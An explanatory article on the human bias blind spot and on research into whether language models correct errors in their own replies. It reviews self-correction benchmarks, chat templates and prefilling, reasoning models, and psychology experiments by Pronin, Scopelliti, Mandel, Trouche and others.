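# The bias blind spot and whether language models can detect their own reasoning biases

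## What do "bias blind spot" and "self-correction" mean?

The bias blind spot is the tendency to judge oneself less affected by biases than other people are. The psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named it in 2002 after the visual blind spot, the part of the field of view where the eye detects nothing.

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes do something that looks similar, but with plain mistakes rather than biases. In an example from Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), a user asks for the sum of 1 + 1. If the model's own reply contains the words "The answer is 3", the model ends its turn without correcting the error, but if the same words are in the user's message, it corrects the answer to 2. The model can evidently do the sum, but whether it corrects the error depends on whose message contains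 it. It is much less clear whether this has anything in common with the human blind spot, partly because psychologists and computer scientists measure different things under similar names.

### Cognitive bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement that pushes answers in a predictable direction. Random errors have no consistent direction, so they roughly cancel out over many attempts. Someone who adds up restaurant bills by hand, for example, will come out too high on some nights and too low on others. But when a house buyer views an expensive property and then estimates the value of an unrelated one, the first price tends to pull the estimate towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If a hundred buyers had all seen the same expensive house first, their errors would be mostly upwards, and averaging their estimates would not remove the error.

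This makes a bias harder to catch than a slip. Anyone can check a sum against the rules of arithmetic, and one wrong sum shows a mistake. But nobody can tell from a valuation of £400,000 alone whether the anchor affected it, and the valuation may even be right. To show that the anchor mattered, an experimenter has to show some buyers an expensive house first and others a cheap one, then compare the two groups' valuations. A single buyer has only one valuation and can't make that comparison. So a model that reliably corrects "1 + 1 = 3" has shown that it can fix a slip, but noticing that a bias shaped an answer is a different ability and needs a different test.

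### How a chat model processes a conversation

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and computes how likely each possible next token is. The software then picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process.

This procedure is the same in a chat. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run openly available models, describes a chat as still a sequence of tokens. Special markers divide the sequence into messages and label each one by role, with "user" for what the person writes, "assistant" for what the model writes, and "system" for standing instructions from the developer. Some formats also have a label for tool output. The markers are a convention that each model learns in training. Two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, use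 different markers. According to the guide, either would perform far worse with the wrong set, and if the software omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The model's earlier replies are more text in this sequence, under the "assistant" label. The model has no separate memory of writing them. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the guide for programmers who build on Claude, a program normally sends the whole conversation again with every request. The programmer can write earlier assistant turns by hand. On some models, the programmer can also write the opening words of the current reply for the model to continue, which developers call prefilling. An experimenter can therefore make almost any sentence look like the model's own.

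"Its own work" therefore means less for a chat model than for a person. A person who rereads their own essay usually remembers writing it. A model processing an earlier reply instead has the reply's role label, position in the conversation and wording, which may or may not resemble what the model would have written. Tsui limits the claims of *Self-Correction Bench* to conversational role because the design cannot separate the label from the text's position, let alone isolate authorship.

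### Chain of thought and reasoning models

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Each new token depends on the text before it, so later steps build on earlier ones, including any that are wrong.

A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought, often with checks and reversals, before it answers. OpenAI released an early and well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. The training of another, DeepSeek-R1, is better documented. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero without any human-written examples of reasoning. Fixed rules determined the model's rewards, which it earned for reaching the correct answer (or writing code that ran properly) and for keeping to a set format. During training, the model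 began to pause and go back over its work, with phrases such as "Wait, let me reconsider". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this habit came from the training itself, not from an outside loop prompting the model to reflect. For the full R1, DeepSeek added curated examples of long reasoning, mainly because R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages.

A reasoning model may make a mistake, notice it and fix it within a single reply, before the user receives an answer, so studies of self-correction need to look at the reasoning that comes before the answer. Experiments from 2023 tested models that weren't trained to do this, and asked them to review an answer only after they had finished it. Their results are good evidence about those models but weak evidence about later ones.

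### Detecting, locating, correcting and rating

Reviewing a piece of reasoning involves several tasks, and a model can succeed at one and fail at another. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) built a collection of 2,186 chains of thought to test some of these tasks separately. In one chain, Google's PaLM 2 has to put four words in alphabetical order: hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone, credulity. The first three steps are sound, but the fourth omits "hypochlorite" and gives the order as credulity, phone, ponderosa. The fifth step then lists all four words in the right order.

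A reviewer detects the error by reporting that the chain contains a mistake somewhere, locates it by naming step four, and corrects it by rewriting that step so that it is right. Rating the work means giving an overall verdict, such as a mark out of ten or a pass. A reviewer who grades the final answer will pass this chain because the final order is correct, but one who grades the reasoning should not.

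Cases like this are common in the collection. Of its 300 chains on logical deduction puzzles, only 45 reached the right answer, yet human annotators found a mistake in 294. So at least 39 of the 45 right answers came from chains with a faulty step. A model that checks only whether its conclusion looks right could approve nearly all of these without checking the reasoning.

Finding a mistake and correcting it are also separate abilities. A student can see that a proof is wrong but not know how to fix it. If a model is told "that is wrong, try again", it may reach the right answer without finding the mistake. For this reason, Tyen and colleagues tested whether models could find mistakes separately from whether they could correct them. Earlier studies had mostly treated self-correction as one process and scored only the final result.

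Detection is hard to measure because a reviewer can look vigilant by objecting to everything. In most of the collection, the researchers deliberately sampled chains so that 85% had wrong answers. They measured how well models told right answers from wrong ones with an F1 score, which combines the share of a reviewer's verdicts that are correct with the share of the relevant cases it finds. A reviewer that called every answer wrong would have scored 78 out of 100, averaged over right and wrong answers in proportion to their number. High detection rates therefore mean little without the rate of false alarms on sound work. The same caution applies to correction, since a model that rewrites its answers freely will spoil some that were right.

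### Self-correction and outside feedback

Researchers use "self-correction" for a wide range of procedures. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a critical survey of the field, describes the usual form as three stages: the model answers, something produces feedback on the answer, and the model uses the feedback to revise its answer. Some methods skip the written feedback and go straight to revision. Others step in after each line of reasoning rather than at the end. The survey's definition also covers revision with the help of a search engine or a program that runs code.

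*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines a narrower term, intrinsic self-correction, as a model's attempt to correct its first answer using only its own capabilities, without outside feedback. The model has only the question and its own output. Outside feedback is any information that the model did not produce by rereading its answer, such as the result of a software test, a passage from an encyclopedia, a comment from a person or another model, or the correct answer.

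Some early studies of self-correction compared each attempt with the answer key and stopped the process as soon as the attempt was right. The model never saw the key, but it reconsidered only its wrong answers, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. This procedure can raise a score without any reasoning. If a model gets 60% of a set of four-option questions right, and then picks at random among the three remaining options for each question it got wrong, one round of "correction" lifts its score to about 73%. Huang and colleagues therefore treat such results as the performance of an oracle, and add that someone who already has the answers has little reason to ask a model for them.

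The review instructions can also add information. If they spell out a requirement that the original question left vague, the second answer may be better only because the question is now clearer. Kamoi and colleagues ask experimenters to start from the best possible initial response by giving the first attempt every resource that the review will have, where feasible. For example, they consider it unfair to let a model use a search engine for the revision when it could have used one from the start.

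Moving an answer from the "assistant" label to the "user" label doesn't fit neatly into these categories. It adds no fact about the problem, but it changes what would naturally come next. A user who asks a question and immediately answers it seems to be inviting a comment, whereas a model that has just given an answer can naturally stop there. A difference between the two conditions may reflect only this, rather than a reluctance to find fault with oneself.

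### Own errors and injected errors

An own error is a mistake the model itself generated. An injected error is one an experimenter wrote into the model's reply or into a message to it. Machine learning papers call own errors "on-policy" and count injected errors among the "off-policy" ones.

The kind of error an experiment uses determines what it can show. A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because it has the knowledge and does not apply it. A model's own errors tend to mix the two causes, since they cluster on problems the model finds hard, where ignorance is always a possible explanation. They also make comparison difficult. As Tsui points out, if an experimenter collects mistakes that a model made and did not fix, the model's correction rate in its own reply is zero by construction. The experimenter can then measure only how many of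 those mistakes the model catches when they are presented as someone else's. Each mistake it catches was within its ability, but the experiment doesn't show whether the rest were.

An experimenter who injects errors can put the same mistake in the user's message and in the model's own reply, then compare the results. If the model corrects the mistake only in the user's message, it had the knowledge to correct it in its own reply. Errors the model makes itself rarely allow such a strong inference. However, injected errors are less realistic. A capable model would hardly ever write "1 + 1 = 3" unprompted, so its behaviour after those words is weak evidence of how it treats the subtler mistakes it does make. Tsui therefore describes the size of the gap found with injected errors as a property of the controlled design, not as an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in everyday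 use. A genuine mistake borrowed from another model's work is more natural, but it is still an injected error for the model being tested.

Reasoning models add a complication because they often have separate fields for the chain of thought and the answer. According to Hugging Face's guide, if a developer prefills the answer, the software closes the reasoning before the model has generated anything, and the model cannot return to it. If the developer prefills the reasoning instead, it stays open. Two experimenters could therefore both report injecting an error into a reasoning model when only one of them had let the model continue reasoning afterward.

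We need the evidence on people and models to answer three questions. The first is whether the model misses the problem at all. If it misses the problem no matter who is named as the author, changing the name won't help, and the model would need better knowledge or outside feedback. The second is whether it misses the problem only in its own work. Testing this requires the same error, or at least errors of matched difficulty, in its own work and in others' work. The third is whether changing the apparent author helps the model fix more of its own real mistakes without damaging more of its correct answers.

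## How strong is the evidence that people see bias in others but not in themselves?

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people rate themselves as less prone to bias than others, in samples of students, airport travellers and paid online participants. There is also good evidence that some of these ratings are wrong. It is much harder to tell which individuals are wrong, and researchers still disagree about why people rate themselves this way.

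### The three studies of 2002

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross first surveyed 24 Stanford students. The students read short descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success but blaming failure on circumstances. The descriptions used neutral words like "effect" and "tendency". The students then rated how strongly they showed each tendency and how strongly the average American did, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly). Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American, and they rated themselves lower on all eight biases.

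Students at a selective university may well reason more carefully than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 students in the following year's class to compare themselves with their classmates instead. The gap shrank, with average ratings of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates, and was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. The students also rated themselves and their classmates on procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy, which is the habit of underestimating how long a task will take. People usually notice these failings in themselves. The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on them, though the difference could be due to chance.

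In a third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco International Airport rated themselves against the average traveller there that day. They too claimed to be less biased on the original eight items. The researchers had added more biases and asked six psychology students to judge how aware people become of each one in themselves. Travellers rated themselves about half a point less biased than "same" on the biases that the students thought people seldom notice in themselves, but almost the same as the average traveller on the more noticeable ones.

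Someone might claim in a survey to be less biased than others and still admit to a bias when a researcher points it out. To test this, Pronin and her co-authors asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, including dependability, objectivity and selfishness. Of these, 79 (87%) rated themselves better than average overall. The researchers then told the students that 70–80% of people consistently do this, and asked how the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 expected a less flattering result. The other 60 said that their ratings were accurate or too modest. If half of the 91 students really were better than average, at most 46 of those 60 could have been right, so at least 14 defended a false claim.

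The last study compared how people judged their own bias and a partner's. Twenty pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence, in which they matched 18 photographs of people to written self-descriptions. The scores were fake. One student in each pair, chosen at random, received 14 out of 18, and the other received 6. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer then rated the test as more valid than the low scorer did. Because the scores were random, a difference in ability cannot explain this pattern.

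Each student next read about people's tendency to think well of tests they have done well on. They then looked at both partners' scores and opinions of the test, and judged how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion. In the 15 pairs that had shown the bias, students rated the influence at 4.30 out of 7 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves. Nearly all of the gap came from the high scorers, who rated it at 5.00 for their partners and 3.67 for themselves. When students instead rated how far each opinion reflected a "self-protective" tendency, the gap was too small to rule out chance.

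In this experiment the partner always had the opposite score, and usually the opposite opinion. Students may have seen more bias in their partners because the two disagreed, not simply because they were judging someone else. Pronin and colleagues acknowledge that they had no condition where the partner's response matched the student's. A cleaner test would keep the judgement the same and change only its apparent author, as in experiments that disguise people's own work as someone else's.

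### How common is the blind spot?

The 2002 samples were small and mostly came from one university. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues built a questionnaire that measures the blind spot in larger groups (*Bias Blind Spot*, 2015). It describes 14 biases, and for each one people rate how biased they and the average American are, from 1 to 7. The researchers subtract each self-rating from the rating for the average American, then average the 14 differences. A score of zero means that the person sees themselves as, overall, no more or less biased than the average American.

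Suppose a woman gives the average American a 6 and herself a 4 on ten of the 14 biases. On three others she gives both a 5, and on the last she gives the average American a 4 and herself a 5. Her differences add up to (10 × 2) + (3 × 0) − 1 = 19, and dividing by 14 gives a score of about 1.36. This is close to the average of 1.48 among 661 US residents who answered online.

A slightly positive score could come from one or two careless answers, so the researchers also tested whether each person's 14 differences were reliably above zero. By a fairly lenient standard, they were for 85.2% of participants, and they were reliably below zero for only one person. A news item in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, *Almost Everyone Believes They Are Less Biased Than Their Peers* (2015), reported that only one of 661 participants claimed to be more biased than average. That overstates the result,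 because about one participant in seven had a score that wasn't reliably different from zero, and some of those scores may have been slightly negative.

Later studies have also found the basic effect. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) report in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* that Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated the 2002 effects in 2021 in a series of preregistered experiments, with plans fixed in advance. Mandel's team found the effect again in two experiments of their own, with 1,057 people from Canada and the United States.

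The size of the effect is less stable. When Mandel's team used the same 14 items as Scopelliti, their participants rated themselves at 4.20 and others at 4.73, a gap about a third as large as Scopelliti's. One likely reason is that Mandel's participants compared themselves with the average survey respondent, while Scopelliti's compared themselves with the average American. The gap also shrank in 2002 when Stanford students compared themselves with classmates. People seem to claim less of an advantage over a group they belong to than over a vaguer group like the general public.

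### Could the people who claim to be less biased be right?

Some people really are less biased than most. A positive difference score on Scopelliti's scale does not distinguish them from people who wrongly believe they are, so the scale can reveal an error only across a group.

Suppose nine people in a group of ten have a true bias level of 3 on the seven-point scale and the tenth has a level of 7, so the average is 3.4. Nearly everyone in this group is less biased than average. If all ten know the true levels and rate themselves accurately, subtracting each self-rating from the average gives nine differences of 0.4 and one of −3.6, which average to zero. The average difference is zero in any group whose members accurately compare themselves with the group's average, so if it is well above zero, some of the ratings must be wrong. Scopelliti's data do not contain a few very biased people whose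 candid answers balance everyone else's, since the lowest score was −1.50.

This argument works only if people compare themselves with a group like their own. Stanford students may be less biased than the average American, and Scopelliti's team say their online participants were not a representative sample either. The surveys of classmates and airport travellers are better, and the study of paired test-takers is better still, because each student was both a rater and someone else's partner. The self-ratings and partner ratings therefore described the same people, so accurate ratings would have produced equal averages.

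People who rate themselves as less biased than others may be right about themselves and too suspicious of everyone else. Pronin and her co-authors cite some support for this in earlier studies, where people exaggerated the role of bias in other people's responses. A reviewer who is too harsh on others needs different help from one who is too lenient with herself, but the difference between self-ratings and ratings of others can be the same for both.

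### Does the blind spot track actual bias?

To find out which individuals are wrong, researchers have to measure people's actual bias as well as their beliefs about it. If people judged themselves accurately, those with the highest blind-spot scores would show the least bias.

Most of the evidence suggests that people who think they are less biased than others are not. According to Mandel and colleagues, West and colleagues tested people on standard bias tasks in 2012 and asked how susceptible they thought they were. People who claimed to resist a particular bias, such as anchoring, were generally no better at resisting it. Scopelliti and colleagues gave 100 people a six-part test of decision-making, which included whether they could ignore money they had already spent. None of the six parts was significantly correlated with the blind-spot score. However, a study of only 100 people could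 easily miss a weak relationship, and some parts of the test were not very reliable.

Evidence on whether more intelligent people have larger blind spots is mixed. In both of Mandel's experiments, people who did better on a short test of cognitive ability had somewhat larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.20). West's team had found a similar pattern, but the more able people in their data were generally no less biased on the actual tasks. In Scopelliti's results, however, people with larger blind spots did slightly worse on one measure, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers.

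Scopelliti's team also tested whether a large blind spot makes people harder to train. They gave 297 people the blind-spot questionnaire, then randomly assigned them to read one of two short articles. One explained the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behaviour by personality and overlook the situation. For example, an observer may conclude that a nervous first-time bungee jumper is an anxious person, even though almost anyone would be nervous before a first jump. The other article described an unrelated study of trust. All participants then answered nine questions designed to bring out the error.

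The training reduced errors among people whose blind-spot scores were below 2.55. It had no significant effect above that level, but most people score well below it. The researchers suggest that a large blind spot may make bias harder to reduce, because people who think they have no problem see no reason to correct it.

Their regression results allow another explanation. Among people who had not received the training, each extra point on the blind-spot scale went with about 14% fewer errors. Among trained people, errors hardly varied with the score. People with large blind spots may have gained less from the training because they had fewer errors to remove, and they made no more errors after it than anyone else. The people who thought themselves less biased seem to have been partly right about this one bias.

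A study of how people use advice gives clearer, though modest, evidence that the blind spot matters for behaviour. Scopelliti's team asked 178 people to estimate the weights of 30 household objects, showed them another person's guess for each, and let them revise their estimates. On average, people with low blind-spot scores moved about 22% of the way towards the other person's guess, compared with about 16% for people with high scores.

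### The introspection illusion

Pronin, in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, names two main causes of the blind spot besides the general wish to think well of oneself. One is the introspection illusion, in which people trust their own conscious thoughts as evidence of whether they are biased but judge others by their behaviour. Most biases operate outside awareness, so someone who searches her thoughts for a bias will usually find nothing, or will remember trying to be fair, and conclude that she was fair.

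In *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross tested this idea with 127 Cornell students. Some students considered whether their ratings of their own personal traits might be biased, and others did the same for another student's ratings. Those judging themselves said they relied more on looking inward for suspect motives (5.38 against 4.39 on a nine-point scale). Those judging someone else said they relied more on general ideas about how people behave (5.74 against 4.60).

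Ehrlinger's team also found that people admit to bias more readily in general than in a particular case. Some of the 99 students in the study predicted how likely they were to get a good job, develop lung cancer or live past 80, while the others only imagined making such predictions. Those who made the predictions saw less wishful thinking in them than the others expected in their own. The introspection illusion would explain this, since people who have just made a judgement can search their recent thoughts and find no bias there. The finding also means that saying "I am sometimes biased" is weak evidence that a person will notice bias in a particular answer.

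The theory that people have poor insight into their judgements is hard to test by asking them how they reached those judgements. Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, relied less on such reports. Pronin describes their experiments in detail in a chapter of Zanna's *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology* (2009). In one experiment, the researchers gave people a test of social intelligence and told all of them that they had done badly. The test-takers thought aloud about whether the test was valid, rated its validity, and judged whether their score had biased that rating. Observers saw the score and the rating and also judged whether the score had biased the rating.

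The more harshly a test-taker criticised the test, the more bias observers saw, with a correlation of 0.48. The correlation between test-takers' criticism and the bias they saw in themselves was only 0.17, which could be due to chance. Those who dismissed the test after a bad score saw no more bias in themselves than those who praised it did.

Half of the observers also heard a recording of the test-taker's thoughts, which let Pronin and Kugler check whether observers see more bias only because they can't access another person's thoughts. These observers saw just as much bias as the others. The recordings would not have helped them find it, since only 3 of 27 test-takers voiced any awareness that they might be biased. Most observers believed the recordings were genuine, so distrust does not explain why they gave the recordings so little weight.

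Another experiment in Pronin's chapter changed what people found when they looked inward. Students at a selective American university read a description, printed on purple paper, of a plan to mark down applicants from the north-eastern states. The experimenter told some of them that the colour irritated people. Students from the Northeast had reason to be annoyed by the plan itself, but those who were told about the colour could blame the paper instead. They rated themselves as less biased than the north-eastern students who weren't told. The remark made no difference to students from elsewhere. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters changed only the explanation for a feeling, and the students' judgements of their own bias changed with it.

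Pronin and Kugler also tried teaching people the limits of introspection. Some students read an article, supposedly from the journal *Science*, about experiments in which unconscious cues guided people's behaviour. Others read an unrelated article. In what they took to be a separate study, all the students then compared their own susceptibility to various biases with that of their classmates. Only the students who had read the unrelated article showed the usual blind spot.

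The result fits the theory, but it is based on what people said about themselves. Students who have just read that people are unaware of what drives them may realise that a modest answer is the sensible one. The experiment did not test whether they then became less biased or better at spotting a bias in a particular judgement, which would be more useful but harder to achieve with one short article.

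### Naive realism and self-enhancement

The other main cause Pronin names is naive realism, the belief that one sees things as they are. People who believe this need to explain why someone who disagrees with them has not seen the obvious, and bias is a convenient explanation. The pairs of test-takers in 2002 fit this account well, because each student was judging someone with the opposite opinion.

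Ehrlinger's team found the same pattern in political disputes. At campus events about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in 2000, they asked Jewish, Arab and Muslim students whether a personal connection to the region gives someone insight or a biased view. Each side thought the other's connection was more biasing than its own. The Arab and Muslim students saw theirs as a real source of insight.

In a further experiment, Cornell students imagined a student panel advising on whether the university should stop considering ethnicity in admissions. Minority students thought that being from a minority would help a panel member see the issue clearly, and that being white would get in the way. White students tended to think the reverse. Both groups favoured people on their own side, even though they weren't rating their own bias. Ehrlinger and colleagues suggest that people use their own thoughts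 as a stand-in for those of someone like them, though group loyalty might produce the same result. In either case, part of the apparent difference between how people judge their own bias and that of others may be a difference between how they judge their own side and everyone else. In the first Stanford survey, students also rated one of their parents and generally thought the parent was about as biased as they were, which hints at the same pattern.

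Self-enhancement, the wish to think well of oneself, is the simplest explanation, and the airport survey gives it some support. The more undesirable a bias seemed to the student raters, the more travellers claimed to be free of it, with a correlation of 0.70. The correlation with how noticeable a bias was (−0.42) was weaker and not statistically significant. But the biases that people seldom notice were also mostly the undesirable ones, so the survey could not separate the effects of undesirability and noticeability. Pronin and her co-authors think the two reinforce each other. People may come to see a failing as normal and forgivable if they often notice it in themselves, but keep attributing it only to others if they never do.

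Other results are hard to explain by vanity alone. Scopelliti's team asked 156 people to compare their abilities with other people's. Those with larger blind spots rated themselves higher at easy tasks such as using a computer mouse, but lower at hard ones such as juggling. People who only wanted to look good would have rated themselves higher at both. A better explanation is that they considered their own ability and overlooked that nearly everyone can use a mouse and hardly anyone can juggle. Blind-spot scores were also unrelated to narcissism and only weakly related to self-esteem. The scores were, however, correlated with a tendency to claim familiarity with things that don't exist, so self-enhancement probably plays some part. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross likewise argue in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* that the blind spot may serve self-enhancement but has other sources too.

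### Do the survey questions create the gap?

Mandel's team raise the more basic doubt that the survey method could produce a gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others without any failure of self-knowledge. Researchers typically tell participants that psychologists have found a certain bias, then ask how strongly the average person shows it. A cooperative participant will believe them and rate the average person fairly high. But the finding is much weaker evidence about any one individual, so participants can rate themselves as they like.

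If the conversational explanation is right, ratings of others should stay close to what the researchers said, while self-ratings should vary more. Both of Mandel's experiments showed this. In the first, 74% of participants gave others an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, but only 50% gave themselves one. The team also tested two other explanations, the introspection illusion and the idea that people with large blind spots really are less biased, and concluded that the conversational explanation had the most support.

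The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Self-ratings would also vary more than ratings of the average person if people simply knew more about themselves than about strangers, since individuals differ and there is only one average. A direct test would change what participants read about people in general and see whether the gap changes. Pronin and her colleagues took a small step in this direction in 2002. After their first survey, they changed "people" to "some people" in the descriptions so that participants would feel less pressure to call everyone biased, and the gap remained.

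The conversational explanation may account for part of the gap in questionnaires, where people rate an imaginary average person. But it does not explain two results from the experiments on specific judgements. Observers used a test-taker's harshness as a sign of bias when the test-takers did not, and a remark about purple paper changed how biased students thought they were.

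## Do people judge their own reasoning more strictly when they think it is someone else's?

People judge their own arguments more strictly when they believe someone else wrote them. In two experiments with logic problems, participants were shown arguments they had written a few minutes earlier as if they were someone else's. Those who believed this rejected more than half of the arguments. They rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, so they were not simply being harsher, but they still rejected about four in ten of the good ones.

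### Disguising people's own arguments

In most studies of the blind spot, people compare themselves with an imaginary average person or with someone who has made a different judgement. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) instead had people judge their own arguments, presented as someone else's. The study relied on choice blindness, people's tendency not to notice when an experimenter has swapped their answer for a different one. In an earlier study by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, people rated how far they agreed with moral statements, and the experimenters reversed some of the answers by sleight of hand. More than half of the participants often missed the switch and gave detailed arguments for the opposite of their original opinion.

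For their first experiment, Trouche and his co-authors recruited 237 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant solved five short logic problems, choosing from five possible answers and explaining the choice. Every problem left one premise unstated. In a problem of this kind, people might learn that a library owns several atlases, none of which are for loan, and have to work out what follows about its books. The unstated premise is that atlases are books, and the valid answer is that some of the books are not for loan. A tempting wrong answer is that none of the books are for loan.

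Participants then saw the problems again. Each problem came with a reminder of their own answer, along with a different answer and a supporting argument attributed to "another participant". They could keep their answer or change it. For four of the problems, the reminder was accurate and the researchers had written the other person's argument. On the remaining problem, the researchers swapped the two answers. For example, if a woman had wrongly answered that none of the library's books are for loan, the reminder would show the valid answer as hers, and her real answer and explanation would appear as someone else's. If she had answered correctly, the reminder would show the most common wrong answer as hers instead.

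At the end, the researchers described the trick and asked whether participants had noticed it. They analysed the swapped problem only for participants who said they had not noticed the trick. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 174 people and added a stage at the start.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who said they noticed the switch | 53% | 46% |
| Own arguments rejected by those who missed it | 60 of 108 (56%) | 50 of 86 (58%) |
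| Rejected when the argument was for a wrong answer | 42 of 64 (66%) | 34 of 49 (69%) |
| Rejected when the argument was for the right answer | 18 of 44 (41%) | 16 of 37 (43%) |

Harshness alone could explain the overall rejection rates, but not the difference between the last two rows. In both experiments, participants rejected arguments for wrong answers about 25 percentage points more often than arguments for right ones. The odds of rejection were 2.7 times as high for wrong answers in the first experiment and 2.9 times as high in the second. Both differences were statistically significant, though the groups were small.

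The second experiment added a stage to test how critical people are of an argument while they are writing it. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem. They then saw the problem again, wrote an argument for their answer and could change that answer. On the problem that the researchers later swapped, people changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, so writing out their reasons had not helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

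This result also makes it less likely that participants improved simply because they had seen the problem before. They had already looked at the problem a second time when they wrote their arguments, and had not improved. Among those who missed the switch, the share with the right answer rose from 43% to 64% only after they judged their own argument believing it was someone else's.

However, the two stages differed in more than the name on the argument. When participants wrote their arguments, they saw only their own answer. When they judged the disguised argument, they also saw a rival answer, which was always right if their own was wrong. Some may have recognized the right answer without finding the flaw in their argument. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed another group to reread their arguments under their own names, beside the same rival answer.

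### The people who noticed the switch

About half of the participants said they had noticed the switch, so the main results exclude them. Participants who had solved the swapped problem correctly were more likely to say they noticed. In the first experiment, 64% of them did, compared with 41% of those who had got it wrong. In the second, the figures were 61% and 30%. The remaining participants had therefore done worse on this problem than those excluded, and more than half of them had started with a wrong answer.

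The conclusion applies only to people who can be fooled about their own reasoning. The stronger reasoners recognized their own arguments, so the experiments cannot show how they would have judged those arguments had they believed someone else wrote them. They could evaluate other people's arguments, since they tended to reject more bad arguments than good ones on the problems without a switch.

Excluding the participants who noticed the switch may also exaggerate how often people reject their own valid arguments when they think someone else made them. People who understood why their answer was valid would probably notice when the screen attributed a different one to them. Those who had the right answer and missed the switch may therefore have included more lucky guessers, who had less reason to stand by their arguments. If so, people who understood the problem better would reject fewer than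 41–43% of their valid arguments.

Some of the people who said they had noticed the switch probably had not, since only 32% of them in the first experiment and 40% in the second could pick out the swapped problem afterwards. Trouche and colleagues still excluded all of them, to be sure that everyone left in the analysis had been fooled. They also checked whether people were hiding their suspicions for fear of losing their pay, by giving half of the participants in the second experiment a written promise that they would be paid whatever they said. Those participants were about as likely as the others to report the switch.

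### Reasoning as a tool for argument

The results fit a theory that Mercier and Sperber had proposed in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). They argue that the main function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments between people. A long philosophical tradition holds instead that reasoning exists to improve an individual's own beliefs and decisions, partly by correcting mistaken intuitions.

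Mercier and Sperber's case starts from a problem with communication. Listeners gain from what others tell them, but speakers may gain by misleading them, and listeners who lost too much this way would stop listening. Listeners therefore need what Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance, which includes judging how far to trust a speaker and checking whether a claim fits with what they already believe. But a listener who only did this would reject many surprising truths. Arguments help both sides, because a speaker can show a doubtful listener that a claim follows from things the listener already accepts, and the listener can check whether it does.

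On this account, it makes sense for people to be lenient with their own arguments and strict with other people's. A speaker can save effort by opening with a rough argument, since the other person's objections will show which parts need work, but a listener who accepted rough arguments would often be misled. A person reasoning alone has nobody to raise objections, so she tends to find reasons for what she already thinks. Mercier and Sperber allow that solitary reasoning sometimes corrects a mistake, but they doubt that this is the main reason people evolved the ability to reason.

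A simpler explanation is that people scrutinize arguments more closely when they disagree with the conclusion, whoever wrote them. Evans, Barston and Pollard found in 1983 that people were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when they agreed with the conclusion. This is an example of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. The disguise in the 2016 experiments changed both the argument's apparent author and the participant's apparent position. The woman in the library example would have believed that someone else wrote the argument and that she had given a different answer.

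Trouche and his co-authors acknowledge the parallel and see it as part of the same pattern, since people who write an argument normally agree with its conclusion. The cause still matters to anyone who wants to use the effect. If the cause is disagreement, putting another name on an argument will help little as long as the reviewer still believes the answer, and it might be better to give her a rival answer to defend. An experiment could separate the effect of disagreement from that of attribution by attributing people's arguments to someone else while telling them truthfully what they had answered. The result wouldn't challenge the evolutionary theory, because people who evolved to be vigilant listeners might also check most carefully when they disagree.

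### Bias that people see in an algorithm

These experiments used logic problems, which have right answers, so they concern mistakes. The closest equivalent for biases is *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024), which reports nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants. The experiments tested whether people see more bias in their own decisions when they think an algorithm made them.

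Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes the first experiment. Participants saw fictional Airbnb listings, each showing a star rating and a distinctively African American or white host name, and rated how likely they were to rent them. The researchers then told them about a finding that a host's race can influence such ratings, and asked them to judge, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that bias had affected a set of ratings. One group saw their own ratings, correctly labelled. A second group was told that their own ratings came from an algorithm, and a third that they came from another person. A fourth group saw the ratings of a real algorithm based on their preferences.

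Participants saw more bias in ratings they attributed to an algorithm or another person than in ratings they knew to be their own, even when the ratings were identical. Later experiments found the same pattern for biases based on gender, age and attractiveness, including in ratings of ride-hailing drivers. The pattern also held for women judging gender bias and Black participants judging racial bias, according to Morewedge's account in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*.

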